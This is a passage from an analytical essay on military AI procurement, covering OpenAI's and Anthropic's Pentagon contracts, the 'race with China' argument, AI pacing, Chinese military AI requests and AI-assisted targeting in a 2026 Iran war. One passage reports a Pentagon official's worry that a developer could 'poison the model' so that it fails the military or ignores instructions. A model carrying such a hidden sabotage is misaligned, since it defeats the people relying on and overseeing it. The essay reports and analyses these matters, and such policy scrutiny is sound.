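The race argument is much clearer in an earlier leak. Poulson's *Leaked details of new collaboration between U.S. and Australian intelligence* describes a closed workshop that Eric Schmidt's think tank held with an Australian institute in late 2023. The organizers wrote in the discussion paper that "Democracies must keep pace with autocracies like China". The confirmed participants included the CIA's chief technology officer and staff from Anthropic, Scale AI and Palantir, and one session covered "quick-wins" in AI for intelligence analysis. The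 paper shows officials and vendors discussing adoption on the premise of a race, which is more than the training slides show, although Poulson does not trace any purchase to the meeting.

### OpenAI's changing terms

OpenAI's position changed quickly after it dropped the ban. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract*. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT on the military's GenAI.mil platform for "all lawful uses". Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, explained that this wording prevented the company from adding its own restrictions. On 27 February OpenAI signed another agreement, which covered classified networks.

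The race argument also came up at an OpenAI staff meeting that day. According to Goldman (2026), employees heard that security officers "can't do their jobs" without surveillance abroad, and that China was already using AI models against dissidents overseas. Chinese surveillance, which had led Poulson to leave Google, was now part of the case for OpenAI's work with the Pentagon.

After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language barring the use of the company's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the department's intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use its services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders could not check these claims.

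Poulson checked OpenAI's assurance about the NSA against the procurement database. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, he reported that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to Cyber Command, which handles cyberwarfare for the military. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA. The contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is a separate organization and teaching its staff to use software is not surveillance, but readers of the statement would probably have liked to know about it. Poulson also noted that the government had committed only $2 million under the better-known $200 million contract, so the Cyber Command contract is the larger source of money so far.

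The Intercept later sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained over 400 pages. The files included a version of OpenAI's contract that called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom decline a request. The Intercept reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that when it asked whether this was the final text, a government lawyer said it was, withdrew the answer within hours, and days later said it was not. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording and that the department had agreed to remove it.

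The Pentagon evidently wanted a more compliant model. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one. In a separate document dated 6 February and signed by both sides, OpenAI accepted a contract version with the same number as the disputed text. The Pentagon's denial covers only "active" contracts, and the government blacked out the whole passage under the same heading in the version signed on 27 February. Releasing the final contract would settle the question, but the government's lawyer could not say when it would be released.

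OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out using its system for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI will place engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help them use the system. These engineers might notice a breach of the limits, but the section on "System Oversight" is blacked out, so the public can't tell what they could do about one.

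### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had accepted the same kind of prototype contract as OpenAI in 2025 and had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th. The same article reports that Hegseth formally declared the company's model, Claude, a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and that his department later ordered its removal within 180 days. The government had never before used that label against an American company, according to Quartz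 (2026).

The Pentagon said it would use AI lawfully and would accept no further limits from a vendor. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military or ignored instructions. That worry would apply to any AI supplier. The objection to vendor limits is harder to dismiss, and some critics of military AI partly share it. Khlaaf told The Intercept that private corporations should not be making decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations", including decisions about guardrails.

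Courts have since disagreed about the label, partly because Hegseth used two different laws to impose it. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court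 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would.

Poulson is unimpressed by Anthropic's stand. He told The American Conservative, for its article *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand*, that the feud was "on brand" and might be a way "for Anthropic to establish itself as #resistance", so that its employees would still feel welcome in liberal circles. In his newsletter, he wrote that the company's projected annual revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March, and concluded that neither the feud nor its war work had hurt the company financially.

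That revenue figure dates from about the time of the designation, far too early to measure the damage. In April the Washington court said Anthropic was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic may well have expected its refusal to please staff and customers, but it would have expected that even if the refusal was sincere, so Poulson's evidence can't show whether it was.

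Poulson is more persuasive on how little the two prohibitions cover. Claude was already in use inside Palantir's Maven system during the war with Iran, and Amodei said on the day of the refusal that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The magazine's writer went further than Poulson and concluded that Anthropic "seems to have few red lines" about the killing of non-Americans. Poulson also overstates his case when he writes that Anthropic has "collaborated" with the CIA since at least late 2023. The workshop paper he published shows only that an Anthropic executive was due to attend a meeting with CIA officials.

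The Pentagon soon had other suppliers. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that start-ups were taking calls from generals and investors by April. In May the department announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (Washington Examiner, *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude within weeks. The Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's terms by going to OpenAI, which signed its classified deal the day after Anthropic refused, much as it could avoid OpenAI's terms in 2023 by going to Microsoft.

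## What the criticism means for slowing and overseeing AI

Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain the Pentagon, because other suppliers were willing. Poulson's own proposals run into the same difficulty. He made them in a 2019 New York Times op-ed, *I Used to Work for Google. I Am a Conscientious Objector*, less than eight months after leaving Google. He asked legislators for explicit whistle-blower protections like those the European Union had just passed, and asked human rights groups to press for legal protection for employees who refuse work on grounds of conscience. He also suggested a legal defence fund to encourage more whistle-blowing, and an international legal instrument binding companies to uphold human rights. American courts had offered little help so far. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing represses, had sued Cisco for allegedly building China a surveillance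 system to track them, and had lost several early rulings.

Poulson called direct action by technology workers "undeniably effective", and one of his main examples was Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. But his own subcontract records later showed that, although the employees had changed what Google sold, the Pentagon could still buy the same work from other companies.

He looks to civil society groups as well as employees. IOL's *Meet the former Google employee, who is connecting the dots*, a reprint of a Fast Company profile, quotes him saying that employees "should have a voice" in whether their companies do weapons work. In a Tech Inquiry discussion, he said that unions often represent workers, whose interests can differ sharply from the public's, and he called for coalitions that include independent civil society groups. He also worries about those groups' independence. Poulson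 (2023), in *How Watchdogs are Silenced*, reported that even Amnesty International had partnered with an organization he describes as Palantir's "beta test-bed".

Poulson pursues disclosure mostly by publishing information himself. In *Easy as PAI*, Poulson (2021) released the software and data behind Tech Inquiry's search tool so that anyone can trace a company's contracts, subcontractors and lobbying. His criticism of the NSCAI's membership suggests that the public also needs to know what government advisers stand to gain. EPIC, the civil liberties group that challenged the commission's secrecy, reports that Eric Schmidt filed a 38-page disclosure of financial conflicts when he joined, far longer than his colleagues' disclosures, and that the government withheld all of it. Watchdogs had to look for his holdings in tax filings instead.

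None of these proposals concerns pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging the development or release of more capable AI so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Poulson doesn't call for slowing AI development or argue against it in either the op-ed or his 2024 investigation of the Pentagon training slides. Anyone using his findings to argue for pacing would have to add several steps to the argument.

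### China as a reason not to regulate

People who oppose regulating AI often say that China won't wait. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, has said his party won't support meaningful AI regulation, because it wants to keep America's technological dominance. The investor Marc Andreessen says that officials who favour regulation change their attitude when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

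Most people can't check claims about Chinese AI themselves, so they rely on witnesses who seem to know. Poulson's evidence bears on how far to trust those witnesses. If a witness sells software to the army, or works for a fund that expected some investments to rise tenfold in a Taiwan crisis, listeners should give that person's claims less weight and ask for evidence that someone else can verify. The witness may still be right.

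Evidence against a claim is more useful than evidence about the person making it. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.) One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's judgment of one claim, but it addresses whether the Chinese project existed, which we could not learn from Altman's finances.

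Even if the whole rivalry with China were exaggerated, that alone would not be a reason to slow AI development. A case for slowing down has to explain the dangers of more capable AI and how a delay would reduce them.

The fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, shows that knowing who funded a message does little to establish whether it is true. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm invests in AI companies, so it had an obvious interest in defeating the bill.

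Whether the warning was true depends on how long the tests would delay an American developer and how far ahead of its Chinese rivals that developer was. A six-week delay would not let China overtake a developer with a year's lead, but it might if the lead was also six weeks. The slogan includes neither number, and finding out who paid for it would not reveal them.

It is also unclear whether the warning killed the bill. Responsible Statecraft notes that industry lobbyists also made ordinary economic arguments against it, and suggests that appeals to national security are especially powerful in Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

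Poulson's kind of scrutiny also applies to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks that has close links with Anthropic. The foundation also funds the journalism centre where the article's author is a resident. Transformer discloses all this, and the foundation, unlike an investor such as Andreessen Horowitz, doesn't expect a financial return. Still, a reader who is wary of the website because of its sponsor should be at least a little wary of Transformer's account of it.

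### Where pacing and opposition to militarization part

Critics of military AI and advocates of pacing both object to how companies use the race argument, but they mostly worry about different things. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says the industry uses the arms race to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications". Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026), written with the Dutch peace organization PAX, warns that AI decision-support systems are making meaningful human control of attacks impossible. These critics object to systems that armies already use, whereas advocates of pacing mainly want to delay systems that nobody has finished building.

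A company could stop training its next model for a year while the Pentagon kept using the current one to choose targets. Ending the Pentagon's use of AI for targeting also would not have to delay any civilian model.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports pacing, but he wants the United States to stay ahead of China and use its lead. He has called for tighter export controls on chips, warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Transformer reports that he described an "entente strategy" in a 2024 essay, in which allied countries would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to key chips. Authoritarian governments could then share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or else face a stronger, AI-equipped military. Khlaaf and Privacy International would be very unlikely to accept that military threat.

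On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable AI. Its smaller-scale research continues.

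These measures slow AI very little. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic may get six useful weeks of security work from the delay. But the small estimate illustrates the problem Google's employees had with Maven, which is that one company's restraint matters much less when its competitors carry on.

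Amodei's two positions are compatible. A country with a longer lead can pause for longer, so chip controls could allow more time for safety work. They could also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate by persuading Beijing that Washington means to keep China weak. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark can't show how Beijing makes decisions, but the participant described a real drawback that supporters of chip controls have to consider.

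Financial interests don't help in deciding between these views, because each company would probably make money from the policy it prefers. Controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company may gain from the policy its chief executive recommends. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies say their preferred policy would help the United States come out ahead.

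It is also hard to blame the race argument on contractors alone, because Transformer traces part of it to people who feared advanced AI. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked at the NSCAI and later in the Biden White House, where he was one of several officials linked to the chip controls of October 2022. Officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to fear the technology and to keep China from getting it first, even without a defence contract. Contractors have nonetheless found the view useful.

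### Evidence from China

The best public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the kind of records Poulson uses. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024. They found that the army sought AI for every domain of warfare, including software to help officers choose targets, sensors to find American ships and submarines, and ways to counter American space systems. One request was for a way to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for facial and gait recognition and for tools to make deepfakes.

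This evidence shows that American salesmen did not invent the military rivalry. The requests are much weaker evidence of how strong the Chinese army is, because a request may not lead to a purchase or a working system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which the researchers take as a sign of experimentation, and they found no requests for major weapons. Classified projects don't appear in the data. The army also wants decision software partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers.

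Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual requests, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check the work. Transformer credits their centre, among others, with shaping American chip policy, so their advice against relaxing the controls is unsurprising. But they do give a reason for it, which is that the army is looking for advanced American-designed chips and already uses Chinese language models trained on American hardware. They also recommend faster American experimentation with military AI, and talks with Beijing about the responsible use of decision software. Washington could do all of this and still require safety tests of civilian models.

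There is less evidence that Beijing is racing to build AGI. Transformer points out that the government's main AI plan, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, helping the economy and coping with an ageing population. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not pooled the country's computing power either, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

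Some Chinese executives, including the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, want to build AGI, but they have far less money than American companies. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are racing for efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robotics, because of industry constraints and Beijing's priorities.

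Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If Beijing's modest aims result partly from a shortage of chips, they might grow once the shortage ends. Supporters of export controls can therefore cite the same facts as people who think the race is a fiction. China could also become dangerous without aiming at AGI. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls China's advanced AI "a serious and growing threat" to American national security.

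Paul Scharre, who works at the same think tank, objects to the phrase "arms race" partly because AI makes up a small share of the American defence budget. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals who drive up each other's military spending unusually fast. In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he adds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon.

The small share of spending is good evidence against comparisons with the nuclear build-up of the Cold War, but it doesn't show that the competition is mild. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 30% a year. Software also costs little to copy, so an army can come to depend on a program that barely shows up in its budget.

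Scharre's comparison of AI with electricity could support the case of the people he disagrees with. He notes that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, but grew by 7% in Russia, which industrialized late. Those gains later became military power. If AI works the same way, a country that adopts it slowly could become much weaker economically and militarily, whether or not there is an arms race.

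He is more worried that belief in a race will lead armed forces to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems, which could cause accidents and unintended escalation. This concern applies whichever country is ahead. Even someone who firmly believes in the Chinese threat has reason to want American military AI tested properly, since a targeting system that fails wouldn't help against China.

### Who checks the targets

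The Pentagon has been doing less of that testing. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. In the center's report *The Business of Military AI*, Ayoub (2026) warns that the Pentagon is spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technologies "at breakneck speed" without adequate safeguards. Ayoub considers the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate from the start, and thinks the Trump administration may weaken them further. He proposes rules and oversight at every stage of a system's life, from purchase and training through later refinement to use in the field.

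This would cover much more than Poulson's contract disclosures, which mostly concern the purchase. It would also answer the Pentagon's complaint that a vendor such as Anthropic should not write the rules of war. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) presents that dispute as a reminder of Silicon Valley's "outsized role in shaping the conduct of war", which it traces to decades of privatization. Limits set by Congress would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape them by changing companies.

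The war with Iran has made the question urgent. American and Israeli forces began the war on 28 February 2026, and Palantir's Maven system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Many teams work at once, so people may have had longer than 86 seconds to check each target, but the pace doesn't show how much checking they did. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

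One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, a model made by Amodei's company. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

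Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. If someone fed Maven an old record that listed the school as a military site, the software may have worked as Palantir designed it while helping officers act on the mistake faster. Slower frontier development would not have prevented that, because Maven was already in service, but a rule requiring someone to confirm the age of the intelligence before each strike might have. Poulson's contract records can identify the companies that built Maven, but the Pentagon would have to release what the system displayed that day, how old the intelligence was, and who approved the target to explain Minab.
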